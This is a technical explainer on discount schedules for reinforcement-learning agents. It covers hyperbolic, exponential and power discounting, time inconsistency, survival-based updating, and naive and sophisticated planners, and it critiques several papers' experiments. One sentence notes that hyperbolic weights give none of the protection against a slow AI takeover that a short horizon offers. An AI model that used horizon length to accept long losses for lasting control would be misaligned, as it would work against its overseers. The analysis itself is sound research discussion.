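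The lifetime is hard to set because designers often don't know how long a system will run, and may decide partly by how well it performs. Letting the lifetime go to infinity avoids having to choose one, but the agent may then postpone acting forever, like the undiscounted agent in the stopping problem. In Hutter's version of that problem, acting for the first time at step k gives a single reward of (k−1)/k.

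An agent with a lifetime of m steps does best to act at the last step. As m grows, the agent waits longer, and in the limit it never acts. Raising γ towards 1 has the same result, which is why Hutter writes that an exponential discounter needs a γ fixed in advance and asks how to fix it.

The long-run average reward is also unaffected by rewards in any finite period. An agent that receives no reward for its first million steps and 1 per step afterwards has the same long-run average as one that receives 1 per step from the start. In some environments the long-run average doesn't exist, because the running average never converges.

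#### When the average and the discounted value agree

Hutter's main theorem in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* is that if the average of an agent's first m rewards converges as m grows, and its discounted value at age k converges as k grows, the two limits are equal. The discounted value is the weighted sum of the rewards from step k onward divided by the sum of their weights, so it lies between 0 and 1 like the rewards. The theorem holds for every reward stream and every fixed-date schedule whose weights never increase and have a finite sum.

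The quasi-horizon measures how far ahead the agent looks. It is the total remaining discount weight divided by the weight of the present step. If it grows at least in proportion to the agent's age, the discounted value converges whenever the average reward does. If it grows at most in proportion to age, the average reward converges whenever the discounted value does. Power schedules meet both conditions, so under them either both limits exist or neither does.

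The table shows what happens with three streams of ones and zeros.

| Reward stream | Average so far | Exponential, γ = 0.9 | Quadratic | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | settles at 1/2 | alternates between 0.53 and 0.47 | settles at 1/2 | settles at 1/2 |
| Runs of 1, 2, 3, 4, … steps | settles at 1/2 | swings between 0 and 1 | settles at 1/2 | settles at 1/2 |
| Runs of 1, 2, 4, 8, … steps | swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | swings between 0 and 1 | swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | settles at 1/2 |

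In the second stream, the runs eventually become much longer than the exponential agent's horizon. Its value is then close to 1 at the start of a run of ones and close to 0 at the start of a run of zeros, because almost all the weight falls on that run. The quadratic agent's horizon grows faster than the runs, so its value covers more and more of them. In the third stream, the runs double in length and grow as fast as the quadratic agent's horizon, so only the harmonic agent's horizon grows faster than the runs.

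Hutter's proof rewrites the discounted value as a combination of running averages. For the quadratic schedule, this guarantees that if the running average stays within 0.01 of its limit from some age on, the discounted value will be within 0.03 of the same limit. For an exponential discounter, the guarantee weakens with age. At γ = 0.99 and age 10,000, the 0.03 margin becomes about 2, which is too wide to constrain a value between 0 and 1.

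The theorem compares two ways of scoring the same stream of rewards, so it doesn't imply that an agent that maximises one score will do well on the other. Suppose that in Hutter's example the reward of (k−1)/k arrives at every step from k onward instead of once. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.99 acts at step 10 or 11 and earns at least 0.9 per step from then on. The quadratic agent acts at step 2, when its horizon is only two steps, and then earns 0.5 per step. Its average and its discounted value both settle at 0.5, as the theorem requires, but it could have earned almost twice as much.

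Becoming far-sighted later doesn't help an agent that has already made an irreversible choice. A designer could start the clock at 100 instead of 1, and the agent would wait until its eleventh step and earn 0.91. But to pick that starting age, the designer has to judge how far ahead a new agent should look, which is the kind of choice quadratic discounting was supposed to make unnecessary.

### A simulation of three schedules

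*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) compared exponential, hyperbolic and power discounting in a small simulated environment. It used AIμ, an agent that knows the environment, so that any differences in behaviour would come from the discounting and not from what the agent had learned.

At every step, the agent can take a reward of 4 or move one place along a chain. Moving gives no reward until the sixth move in a row, which gives 1,000 and returns the agent to the start. Taking the 4 also returns it to the start. Over 200 steps, an agent that always moves collects the large reward 33 times, for a total of 33,000, while one that always takes the small reward gets 792.

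The agent chose its actions by Monte Carlo tree search, a method that simulates many sequences of actions and concentrates on the most promising ones. With exponential and hyperbolic discounting, it ran 10,000 simulations per decision and looked ten steps ahead. With power discounting, it ran 100,000 simulations and looked seven steps ahead, the minimum needed to reach the large reward. To detect inconsistency, Lamont and colleagues recorded the agent's plan at each step and checked whether its next action followed that plan.

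| Schedule | Behaviour | Total reward | Departures from the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ from 0.1 to 0.4 | always takes 4 | 792 | none |
| Exponential, γ from 0.6 to 1 | always goes for 1,000 | 33,000 | none |
| Power, β = 1.01 | takes 4 at first, goes for 1,000 later | 15,412 | none |
| Hyperbolic, κ = 1.8 | always takes 4, always plans to go for 1,000 next | 792 | every step |

#### The exponential agents

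At γ = 0.6, the half-life is 1.4 steps, but the agent still worked towards a reward at the end of a six-step chain. It did so because, by the break-even formula, a reward 250 times as large is worth a wait of almost 11 steps. At γ = 0.4, the longest worthwhile wait is 6 steps before accounting for the small rewards the agent gives up along the way, so the choice is close.

At γ = 0.5, the agent switched erratically between the two behaviours. Lamont and colleagues attributed this to the search, which could not reliably distinguish two options of similar value. Even at γ = 0.5, the large reward should be worth at least twice as much as the small ones it replaces. But the search divides all values by the largest possible total, 10,000, which reduces a difference of about 8 to 23 points to 0.0008 to 0.0023, small enough for sampling errors to easily hide.

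#### The power agent

The power agent took the small reward for about the first 100 steps. It then began to alternate between collecting a large reward and taking the small one for a few steps. These stretches of small rewards became shorter until it went only for the large reward. Its total of 15,412 corresponds to 15 large rewards and 103 small ones. Lamont and colleagues present this as showing that the agent's effective horizon grows, making it too short-sighted at first and far-sighted later.

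The published weights don't support that interpretation. At step 1, a reward at step 6 has the weight 6^(−1.01), or 0.164, so the 1,000 is worth about 164. Taking the small reward at all six steps is worth less than 10, so an agent that calculated correctly would go for the large reward from the beginning. The half-weight horizon supports the same conclusion, because at β = 1.01 it is about 10³⁰ times the agent's age. The early short-sightedness must have another cause, such as the search or a difference between the formula and the program. The experiment is therefore poor evidence for the theory of growing horizons, though the theory doesn't depend on it.

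#### The hyperbolic agent

Lamont and colleagues varied κ from 1 to 3 in steps of 0.2. At κ = 1.8, the agent planned at every step to take the reward of 4 now and then make the six moves to the reward of 1,000. At the next step it made the same plan again, so it never started the six moves. They describe the agent as "eternally procrastinating".

The hyperbolic agent and an exponential discounter with γ = 0.1 both take the 4 at every step and finish with 792, so their actions alone don't distinguish them. But at every step the hyperbolic agent plans to collect the distant reward later. It never does because of the way its discount weights change between steps, and a longer search would not correct this.

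The two published versions of the paper give opposite results for the other values of κ. In the full version, Lamont and colleagues report that the agent always took the small reward when κ was 1.8 or lower, and went for the large one when κ was higher. In the conference version, they report that the agent was far-sighted below 1.8 and short-sighted from 1.8 upward. The direction in the conference version is more plausible, because a larger κ means steeper discounting.

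Neither version fits the printed formula, which gives a reward n steps away a weight of 1/(1 + κn). At κ = 1.8, the reward of 1,000 is worth 100 if it counts as five steps away and about 85 if it counts as six. The alternative is a reward of 4 now. Even if the agent took the 4 at every step until the large reward was due, those small rewards would be worth a total of only about 8. The agent should therefore strongly prefer the large reward at κ = 1.8, and should still prefer it at κ = 3, the highest value tested.

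The agent procrastinates only if it loses less than 4 by receiving the 1,000 one step later. At κ = 1.8, it would lose 11 to 15, so it should set off at once. The loss falls below 4 only when κ is about 6 or 8, depending on how one counts the steps. Above that level, an agent that calculated correctly would procrastinate for ever, just as Lamont and colleagues describe. Hyperbolic discounting can produce this behaviour in their environment, but the formula as printed doesn't explain why it appeared at 1.8 and at no other value.

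## Hyperbolic discounting from an unknown risk of ending

Hyperbolic weights can come from a reasonable belief, although they look like a defect in the simulation by Lamont and colleagues, where the hyperbolic agent kept planning to collect a large reward and never set off. Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that these weights suit an agent that faces a constant risk of its future ending but doesn't know how large the risk is. Whether such an agent keeps to its plans depends on how it treats its survival so far.

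### Averaging over the risk

Suppose an agent's chance of surviving each step is fixed at either 0.5 or 0.99, and it considers the two equally likely. Its chance of surviving one step is the average, 0.745. Its chance of surviving ten steps is 0.45, because it is very likely to survive them if the risk is low. Applying the 0.745 average at every step would give only 0.05. The weight on a future reward falls by about 25% over the first step, but by only 1% between the tenth and the eleventh.

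Sozou's result extends this to a continuous range of risks. In the version that Fedus and colleagues give, the risk has a hazard rate λ, and the agent survives n steps with probability e^(−λn). When λ is small, it is roughly the chance of ending at each step. If the agent knows λ, the weights are exponential with γ = e^(−λ). If it doesn't, it has to average over the possible values. Suppose they follow an exponential distribution with mean κ, so that the density at λ is (1/κ)e^(−λ/κ) and low rates are more likely than high ones. The chance of surviving n steps is then

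∫ (1/κ) e^(−λ/κ) × e^(−λn) dλ = (1/κ) / (1/κ + n) = 1/(1 + κn)

where the integral runs over all λ from zero up. This is the hyperbolic schedule, and its parameter κ is the average hazard rate. With κ = 0.01, a reward 100 steps away has a weight of 0.5, compared with 0.37 for an agent that knows the rate is 0.01. At 1,000 steps the weights are 0.09 and 0.00005.

Other beliefs about the risk produce other schedules. If every rate between 0 and κ is equally likely, the weight is (1 − e^(−κn))/(κn). All these derivations assume the rate stays constant. Fedus and colleagues note that a real hazard may change over time and may depend on what the agent does, since a policy that leads into dangerous situations raises the risk. A discount schedule fixed in advance can't represent such a hazard.

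### Updating on survival

An agent that has survived for a while has evidence that the risk is low. After m steps, Bayes' rule multiplies the density at each λ by e^(−λm), the probability of having survived that long. The result is another exponential distribution, with a smaller mean of κ/(1 + κm). The agent's weights are therefore still hyperbolic, but flatter than before.

The table shows the effect for κ = 1. The last column is for an agent that ignores the fact that it has survived so far and restarts the schedule at every step.

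| Steps survived | Average hazard rate | Weight of the next step, updated | Weight of the next step, restarted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 9 | 1/10 | 10/11 | 1/2 |
| 99 | 1/100 | 100/101 | 1/2 |

The figure of 10/11 is also the ratio of the original weights at delays of ten and nine steps, 1/11 and 1/10. This holds in general, since an agent that updates after m steps gives a reward n steps further on the weight

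(1 + κm)/(1 + κ(m + n))

which is its original weight for that date divided by its original weight for the present one. Updating on survival therefore turns the hyperbolic schedule into a fixed-date schedule, and by Lattimore and Hutter's theorem the agent is time-consistent. Survival doesn't count as unexpected news here, because the agent's plan only ever applied to the case in which it survived.

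In the earlier example of a preference reversal, the agent gave up a reward of 1.5 for a reward of 1 one step sooner because it restarts its discount schedule. If it instead updated on its survival, it would value the larger reward at 1.5 × 11/12 = 1.375 when the tenth step arrived, and would wait as planned.

Sozou's argument justifies hyperbolic weights on future rewards, but not changing one's mind as those rewards get closer. Fedus and colleagues illustrate the argument with a stranger who offers $1 million now or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the money now, because the stranger may not keep the promise. If the choice were between $1 million in 365 days and $1.1 million in 366, many would choose the larger sum, because a promise that has held for 365 days will probably hold for one more. When day 365 comes, the promise has held for a year, so by the same reasoning the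 person should still wait. Taking the $1 million then would make sense only if the risk had become as uncertain as it was at the start, for example because a new stranger was making a new promise.

Even a risk that changed at every step wouldn't justify restarting. If a new hazard rate were drawn for each step from the same distribution, the chance of surviving any one step would be 1/(1 + κ). The chance of surviving n steps would be 1/(1 + κ)^n, so the discount weights would be exponential.

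### How far a hyperbolic agent will wait

A hyperbolic agent prefers a reward R after n steps to a reward r now if R/(1 + κn) is greater than r, which means that

n < (R/r − 1)/κ

This break-even delay grows in proportion to the stake, whereas the exponential one grows only with the logarithm of the stake. The table compares a hyperbolic schedule with κ = 0.01 and an exponential schedule with γ = 0.99, which discount the first step almost equally, by factors of 0.9901 and 0.99.

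| R/r | Hyperbolic, κ = 0.01 | Exponential, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10 steps | 9 steps |
| 2 | 100 | 69 |
| 10 | 900 | 229 |
| 1,000 | 99,900 | 687 |
| 1 million | 99,999,900 | 1,375 |

The two agents behave similarly when the later reward is only slightly larger. For a thousandfold reward, the hyperbolic agent will wait about 145 times as long. A larger κ makes it more obvious that this agent is impatient over short delays but will wait a long time for a large reward. With κ = 1, it takes a reward of 1 now over 1.9 at the next step, yet it will give up 1 now for 1,000 at any delay below 999 steps. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.5 is just as impatient over the first step but will wait only 9 steps for the 1,000.

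If the agent updates on its survival, it also becomes willing to wait longer for a larger reward as it ages. After m steps, the break-even delay between taking r now and waiting for R is (R/r − 1) × (1/κ + m). With κ = 0.01, the longest wait for a thousandfold reward rises from 99,900 steps at the start to about 1.1 million after 1,000 steps. Agents using Hutter's power schedules also become willing to wait longer as they age.

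Lasting gains are a more extreme case because hyperbolic weights have an infinite sum. Any improvement that continues for ever therefore outweighs any finite loss of reward, however late the improvement begins. With rewards capped at 1, an exponential discounter with γ = 0.99 that gets 0.9 per step would accept at most 10 steps without reward to get the maximum for ever afterwards. A hyperbolic discounter would accept any finite number of such steps, so hyperbolic discounting gives none of the protection against a slow takeover that a short exponential horizon can give.

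The agent's willingness to wait this long depends entirely on its belief that the risk could be almost zero. An exponential distribution gives such low rates enough probability to make the agent's expected lifetime infinite. Suppose instead that the agent is sure the hazard rate is at least 0.001, and that only the part above this minimum is exponentially distributed with mean 0.01. Its weights become e^(−0.001n)/(1 + 0.01n), and its longest wait for a thousandfold reward drops from 99,900 steps to about 3,360. The two beliefs would be hard to tell apart from ordinary experience, because survival over the first hundred steps is nearly as likely under one as under the other.

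### Hyperbolic values from many exponential ones

Most learning algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which says that the value of a state is the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state. The equation needs the weight to shrink by the same factor at every step, and hyperbolic weights don't. Fedus and colleagues got around this with the identity

∫ γ^(κn) dγ = 1/(1 + κn)

where γ runs from 0 to 1. A hyperbolic weight is thus an average of exponential weights, so the hyperbolic value of a policy is the same average of its exponential values. An agent can learn each exponential value with the ordinary equation and then combine them.

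In practice, an agent can learn value functions for only a finite number of discount factors. Fedus and colleagues used one neural network with a shared body and a separate small output layer for each discount factor, then added the outputs using fixed weights. This approximates hyperbolic discounting well at short delays but gives too little weight to rewards at long ones. With κ = 1 and ten evenly spaced discount factors from 0.05 to 0.95, a reward ten steps away gets a combined weight of 0.087, close to the correct 0.091. At 100 steps, the weight is 0.0006 instead of 0.0099. The largest discount factor contributes nearly all the weight at long delays, so discounting becomes approximately exponential again.

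Fedus and colleagues reduced the problem by choosing more values of γ near 1, but no finite set removes it. Moghimi and colleagues later used the same method to choose ten discount factors, all below 0.999, for an experiment with κ = 0.05. These produce a weight below 10⁻⁸ at 10,000 steps, compared with 0.002 under true hyperbolic discounting. Agents trained this way therefore discount hyperbolically over hundreds of steps but lack the very long planning horizon that the break-even formula implies.

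#### Choosing a path under an unknown risk

To test the method, Fedus and colleagues built Pathworld, a small environment in which the agent chooses one of several paths and follows it to the end. Path i takes i² steps and ends in a reward of i, so longer paths give larger rewards but expose the agent to more risk. The agent trained without risk, using hyperbolic weights. In the test, each episode had its own hidden hazard rate, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05, and the agent lost the reward if the episode ended before it finished the path.

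The true expected reward of path i is i/(1 + 0.05i²). Paths 4 and 5 are both worth 2.22, and path 10 is worth 1.67. An agent with γ = 0.975 also picks path 4, but it overvalues that path at 2.67 and undervalues path 10 at 0.80. It would choose poorly among the remaining paths if the best ones were closed.

Fedus and colleagues measured the average squared error of each agent's values across all the paths. They then repeated the test with hazard rates drawn from a uniform distribution with the same mean.

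| Schedule | Error, exponentially distributed risk | Error, uniformly distributed risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, κ = 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.235 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.95 | 1.461 | 0.470 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.975 | 0.566 | 0.266 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.99 | 2.288 | 4.029 |

The error of 0.002 confirms that the approximation works, but it was bound to be small because the weights matched the risk exactly. The uniform test is more informative, and there the hyperbolic agent only slightly outperformed the best exponential agent. Fedus and colleagues also tested hyperbolic agents with the wrong κ, and the errors were 0.493 for κ = 0.1, 0.814 for κ = 0.025 and 1.281 for κ = 0.2. They conclude that a wrong κ generally produces less error than a single γ. This holds when γ is badly chosen, but two of the three agents with a wrong κ did worse than the exponential agent with γ = 0.975.

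Pathworld also can't reveal any inconsistency, because the agent makes its only decision before any time has passed, when a restarted schedule is the same as an updated one.

#### Atari games

Fedus and colleagues next applied the method to Atari 2600 games, a standard test for learning agents. They added the extra discount factors to Rainbow, a strong agent that combines several improvements to Q-learning. The hyperbolic version beat the original in 14 of 19 randomly selected games.

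Unlike Rainbow, the new agent learned values for many discount factors and combined those values hyperbolically to choose its actions. To separate the effects of these two changes, Fedus and colleagues trained another agent that learned all the values but acted only on those for a single fixed γ. It did nearly as well, with no significant difference between the two agents. The improvement therefore seems to come from learning over several horizons rather than from acting hyperbolically.

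Researchers call such extra learning an auxiliary task. The network must predict rewards over short and long periods from the same internal description of the game, which probably makes that description hold more useful information. The task also improved the performance of a simpler agent, C51, in 9 of 10 games. It combined badly with prioritised replay, which makes the agent learn more often from experiences it predicted poorly, and performance fell in 4 of 10 games.

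In the small grid worlds too, the discount factor mattered mainly through its effect on learning. Hyperbolic choices were also unlikely to help in Atari, because the games contain little of the unknown, constant risk that would justify them.

### A policy that ignores elapsed time

The agent that Fedus and colleagues trained chooses its action from the current state of the game and always combines its exponential values with the same weights. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl objected in 2022 that the best policy for a non-exponential discount schedule has to depend on how much time has passed. Moghimi and colleagues take up the objection, and write in a post about their work that fixed weights reset the agent's "time zero" at every step.

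The agent with two possible survival rates has discount factors of 0.5 and 0.99, weighted equally, and can repeatedly choose between a reward of 1 now and 1.2 at the next step. If it keeps the weights equal at every step, it always values the later reward at 1.2 × 0.745, or 0.89, and takes the 1. If it follows its original discount schedule, it also takes the 1 at the start, but after ten steps it gives the next step a relative weight of 0.989, values the later reward at 1.19, and waits. A policy that sees only the state can't follow that schedule, because it would have to choose differently at different times in the same state.

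#### Changing the weights over time

The remedy that Moghimi and colleagues propose keeps the set of exponential values but changes how the agent combines them. If the discount factor γᵢ starts with weight wᵢ, its weight after t steps is

wᵢγᵢ^t / (w₁γ₁^t + w₂γ₂^t + …)

This is Bayes' rule for survival in another form. Each γᵢ is a possible probability of surviving a step, wᵢ is the initial probability that γᵢ is the true value, and γᵢ^t is the corresponding probability of surviving t steps. In the example above, the weight on 0.5 falls from one half to 0.1% after ten steps.

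Moghimi and colleagues instead justify the formula by assuming precommitment. The agent adopts one objective at the start and keeps to it, so its later decisions serve its initial preferences. This assumption matters when the weights express a preference for earlier rewards rather than a risk of ending. An agent that prefers the present each time it chooses has no reason of its own to follow the updated weights, and the method makes it act on the preferences it had at the first step.

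For tasks with a known end, Moghimi and colleagues also give an exact method that works backwards from the last step. At each step, it multiplies the value of the next step by the ratio of the next step's hyperbolic weight to the current one's. For κ = 1, these ratios are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, from the first step onward. In an endless task the ratios approach 1 and the calculation may never converge, so they either cap the ratio or multiply the hyperbolic weight by an exponential one. The second option has the same form as the discount schedule for an agent that is sure of some minimum risk.

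#### Options, landings and savings

Two of their experiments compare the new agent with one that uses fixed weights. In the first, the agent holds an option to sell an asset for 100. The asset's price fluctuates around 100, and at each step the agent can sell and collect the difference or wait for a lower price. If it never sells, it receives the option's value at expiry. The second is a simulated lunar landing in gusty wind, with four actions. A successful landing typically earns 100 to 140 points in total, and a crash deducts 100.

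The agent with changing weights earned higher returns in both tasks, but the option task doesn't isolate the effect of consistency. An option has an expiry date, so knowing the time helps an agent decide when to sell under any discount schedule.

In a third experiment, an agent invests savings of 100 over 30 steps. It can buy an early goal for 100 halfway through or a late goal, worth twice as much, for 150 at the end. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent bought each goal.

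| Schedule | Early goal | Late goal |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 23% | 74% |
| Exponential, γ = 0.99 | 28% | 70% |
| Hyperbolic, κ = 0.05 | 44% | 59% |

Moghimi and colleagues interpret the last row as a preference reversal that exponential discounting can't capture, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The two goals are the only rewards, so only their relative weight affects the best policy. The hyperbolic schedule gives the late goal 0.7 times the weight of the early one. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9765 would apply the same ratio and so have the same best policy. The hyperbolic agent may have bought the early goal more often just because it discounted the second half of the period more steeply than γ = 0.99 does.

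The agent's attitude to risk made a bigger difference than the discount schedule. When Moghimi and colleagues trained the agent to maximise its average result in the worst 10% of cases, it bought the early goal in 89% of runs without discounting and 84% with hyperbolic weights. An observer who saw only these purchases might mistake the agent's caution for impatience.

#### Atari again

The largest test covered 50 Atari games, with three training runs per game and agent. Moghimi and colleagues compared their agent with four others.

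| Compared with | Games won | Median improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, fixed weights | 39 of 50 | 18% |
| Hyperbolic, fixed weights, knows the time | 33 of 50 | 8% |
| Exponential, γ = 0.99 | 40 of 50 | 51% |
| Learns ten discount factors, acts on the largest | 36 of 50 | 17% |

The second row is the most useful comparison. Giving the fixed-weight agent a clock more than halved the median improvement, so much of the advantage in the first row came from knowing the time. The remaining 8% improvement is better evidence for the changing weights, though it comes from only three runs per game.

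Even that gain may not come from consistency itself. The changing weights shift towards the largest discount factors during an episode, so the agent becomes more far-sighted as it plays, and a longer horizon might help in many games whether or not it follows from the original schedule. The agent in the last row always uses the longest horizon and still did worse, but neither exponential agent had access to the time, so this comparison can't show which explanation is right. All the agents trained for a fifth of the usual number of frames, and some of the differences might shrink with full training. Moghimi and colleagues also left out five particularly difficult games, including *Montezuma's Revenge*.

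### Learning without the Bellman equation

Moghimi and colleagues adapt the Bellman equation to each date, whereas Ko and Huh (2026) abandon it in *Beyond the Bellman Recursion*. They first separate two properties that exponential discounting combines. A schedule is multiplicative if discounting from one date to a later one gives the same result as discounting in two stages through any date in between. It is time-homogeneous if the discount depends only on the delay. These are the fixed-date and sliding properties under other names.

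A hyperbolic agent that updates on its survival has a multiplicative discount schedule, so the Bellman equation still works, but the policy must depend on the date. If the agent instead restarts its discounting at each step, its schedule is time-homogeneous, and the Bellman equation fails because the agent at the next step values the future differently. When a schedule is neither multiplicative nor time-homogeneous, the equation fails and the policy must also depend on the date.

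Ko and Huh replace the equation with Pontryagin's maximum principle, a result from the 1950s about controlling systems that change continuously. The principle uses the marginal value of the state, which is how much the total return would rise if the state were slightly better. For example, an agent deciding how fast to spend its savings does best at the rate where the satisfaction from spending a little more equals the marginal value of the money it would otherwise keep. The agent can find that rate without knowing the total return a given balance would bring.

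The method first trains a rough policy by simulating many possible futures and adjusting the policy to increase the discounted return. Then, for a given state and date, it simulates more futures under that policy and calculates how a small change in the starting state would have changed each return. The average of these effects estimates the state's marginal value, and the method picks the action that best balances immediate reward against this value. All the discount weights start from the date of the decision.

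Ko and Huh's method avoids the long chains of value estimates through which errors can spread. They report that in tests with hyperbolic and survival-based discounting in several dimensions, it was more accurate and stable than methods based on learned values or on solving equations for the whole problem. They also prove that, under certain local conditions, the chosen actions stay close to the exact solution if the rough policy is nearly right and the estimates are accurate.

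The method needs a simulator or learned model that can compute how a small change in the state affects everything afterwards. Physical and financial models often allow this, but an Atari game doesn't directly. The method of Moghimi and colleagues has roughly the opposite limits, since it works on Atari but only when the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions.

The two methods also aim at different solutions when a schedule is inconsistent. Moghimi and colleagues hold the agent to its first plan. Ko and Huh use separate weights for each moment, and in general no policy is best under all of them. Their method therefore looks for an equilibrium policy, from which the agent would gain nothing by briefly deviating at any one moment.

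## Naive and sophisticated agents on the way to a restaurant

If nothing holds a time-inconsistent agent to its first plan, its behaviour depends partly on what it expects to choose later. A naive agent plans as if its future selves will weigh rewards as it does now, while a sophisticated agent correctly predicts their choices and plans around them. This distinction goes back to Strotz. Of two agents with the same discount schedule and tastes, one can be naive and the other sophisticated.

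### Two routes past a donut shop

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) illustrates the difference with two hyperbolic discounters, Alice and Beth, who cross a grid to find somewhere to eat. The map has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two identical donut shops, D1 and D2. D1 is slightly closer to the starting point. The shortest route to the café passes D2, and a longer route past the noodle shop avoids it.

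Alice is naive. She sets off for the café by the shortest route but goes into D2 when she reaches it. Beth is sophisticated and has similar tastes. She predicts that she would give in at D2, so she takes the longer route and eats at the café.

The model gives each restaurant one utility on arrival and another one step later, so it can represent food that is tempting when nearby. For example, it reproduces both paths if a donut is worth 6 on arrival, the café meal is worth 20 one step after arrival, and κ = 1.

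| Option | Steps until the reward | Value at the start | Value at the door of D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donut at D1 | 2 | 2.0 | – |
| Donut at D2 | 3 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Café, short route | 6 | 2.9 | 5 |
| Café, long route | 8 | 2.2 | – |

At the start, the café by the short route has the highest value, so Alice heads for it. Three steps later the donut is worth 6 and the café 5, so she takes the donut. Beth foresees this switch, so she treats the short route as leading to a donut worth 1.5 from the start. She takes the long route instead, because its value of 2.2 is higher than both that and the 2.0 from D1.

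If the long route were closed, Beth would go straight to D1, since she would end up with a donut anyway and D1 is closer. If the café meal were worth 30, she would take the short route, because she would correctly predict that she could walk past D2.

### The term that differs

Evans and colleagues write both agents with one equation. Let U(s, a) be the utility of taking action a in state s, and let d be the delay at which the agent is imagining this happening. The value of the action is

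value(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + κd) + expected value(s′, a′, d + 1)

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the agent expects to take there. Write C(s, d) for the choice an agent makes in state s when it counts delays from d. The two agents differ only in how they predict a′:

- Naive: a′ = C(s′, d + 1)
- Sophisticated: a′ = C(s′, 0)

When either agent acts, it sets d to 0. The sophisticated agent therefore predicts its later choices with the same calculation it will use when it makes them, while the naive agent keeps counting d from the present. When Alice imagines herself at D2, she compares a donut worth 1.5 with a café meal worth 2.9 and predicts that she will walk on. Beth values the same two options at 6 and 5 and predicts that she won't.

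The choice C is also noisy. The agent takes each action with probability proportional to e^(α × value), so it acts at random when α = 0 and almost always takes the action with the highest value when α is very large.

### What an observer can infer

Evans and colleagues wanted to learn people's preferences from their choices. Most programs for this purpose assume that people choose well apart from random mistakes. If someone smokes every day while wishing to quit, such a program would infer that they simply like smoking.

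Their own program compares many possible agents, which differ in their utilities, beliefs about which restaurants are open, noise, κ, and whether they are consistent, naive or sophisticated. It then uses Bayes' rule to infer which of them probably took the observed path.

Alice's path is strange for a consistent agent that knows the map. If she wanted a donut, D1 was closer, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking. The program infers that she is either very noisy or naive. If she is naive, she must prefer the café, but not by much. With the numbers above, her path fits only if the café meal is worth between 14 and 24. Below 14 she would have gone to D1, and above 24 she would have resisted D2. Beth's path fits a narrower range, 18 to 24, because below 18 the long walk isn't worthwhile.

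In another test, the program received three trips, two ending at a donut shop and one at the café. It gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. A version that didn't allow for time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and could explain the café trip only as noise.

#### Comparison with people

Evans and colleagues gave people the same puzzles. In the first experiment, 120 people saw earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café, then saw either Alice's path or Beth's and rated four explanations for it. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's path and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's.

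The second experiment left out the earlier trips and whether the walker knew which places were open. People wrote their own explanations, and they mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. For example, the walker might not have known about D1, or might have been heading for a noodle shop that turned out to be closed. The program's three most likely explanations for each path matched people's. It ranked time inconsistency below the others because that explanation works only for a narrow range of utilities.

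For the three trips, 54% of 50 people inferred a preference for the café, close to the program's 0.59. But the margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the result is compatible with an even split. It shows little more than that many people don't simply count visits. Agreement with people is also an imperfect test of accuracy, since people can misjudge each other's motives. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority.

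#### A limit on inference

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, describe an agent that can buy a gym membership for 1. Exercising costs 16 at the next step and brings a benefit of 30 a step later. Under hyperbolic discounting with κ = 1, which divides a reward t steps away by 1 + t, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start. Once the agent has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so it prefers to go home.

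A naive agent therefore buys the membership and never uses it, while a sophisticated one doesn't buy it. An observer could easily mistake the sophisticated agent for one that doesn't value exercise.

Skalse and Abate prove that the problem is general. Even with unlimited observations of an agent that discounts non-exponentially, too many reward functions usually remain possible to identify the policy that would be best for it. Most of their results assume tasks that are sure to end. The program applied to Alice and Beth can still give answers because it starts with assumptions about which agents are likely, but its answers depend on those assumptions. When Evans and colleagues changed the starting assumptions to make high noise less likely, the figure of 0.59 rose.

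### Backward induction, and how foresight can hurt

When a task has a last step, a sophisticated agent can find its plan by backward induction. It works out what it will do at the last step, then what it will do one step earlier given that choice, and so on back to the present.

*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) applies this method to people who give full weight to the present and multiply everything later by the same bias factor, here 1/2. Their weights of 1, 1/2, 1/2 and so on form a sliding but non-exponential schedule.

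In their example, someone has a ticket to see one film in the next four weeks. The weekly films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, in that order. An unbiased agent waits for the film worth 13. The table shows what the two biased agents compare each week.

| Week | Film now | Naive agent expects, halved | Naive choice | Sophisticated agent expects, halved | Sophisticated choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6.5 | wait | 2.5 | go |
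| 2 | 5 | 6.5 | wait | 4 | go |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 | go | 6.5 | go |
| 4 | 13 | – | – | – | go |

The naive agent expects to wait for the 13, but takes the 8 in week 3. The sophisticated agent works backward. It predicts that it would take the 8 in week 3, so in week 2 waiting would be worth only 4 and it would take the 5. Because it correctly predicts that it would give in later, waiting in week 1 is worth only 2.5, and it takes the 3, the worst film.

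The result reverses when the same numbers are losses. Suppose the agent must write a report on one of the four Saturdays and miss that week's film. A consistent agent writes it in week 1 and loses 3. For the naive agent, half of next week's loss is always smaller than this week's loss, so it puts the report off until the deadline and loses 13. The sophisticated agent knows that it would not write the report in week 3, so in week 2 it compares a loss of 5 with half of 13 and writes the report. It can predict this in week 1, so it waits a week and loses 5.

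In both cases the sophisticated agent values waiting less than the naive one does. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that, with a single task, the sophisticated agent never acts later than the naive one. Acting sooner helps an agent that is tempted to put off a cost, but it can hurt one that is tempted to take a reward early.

#### Large losses from a small bias

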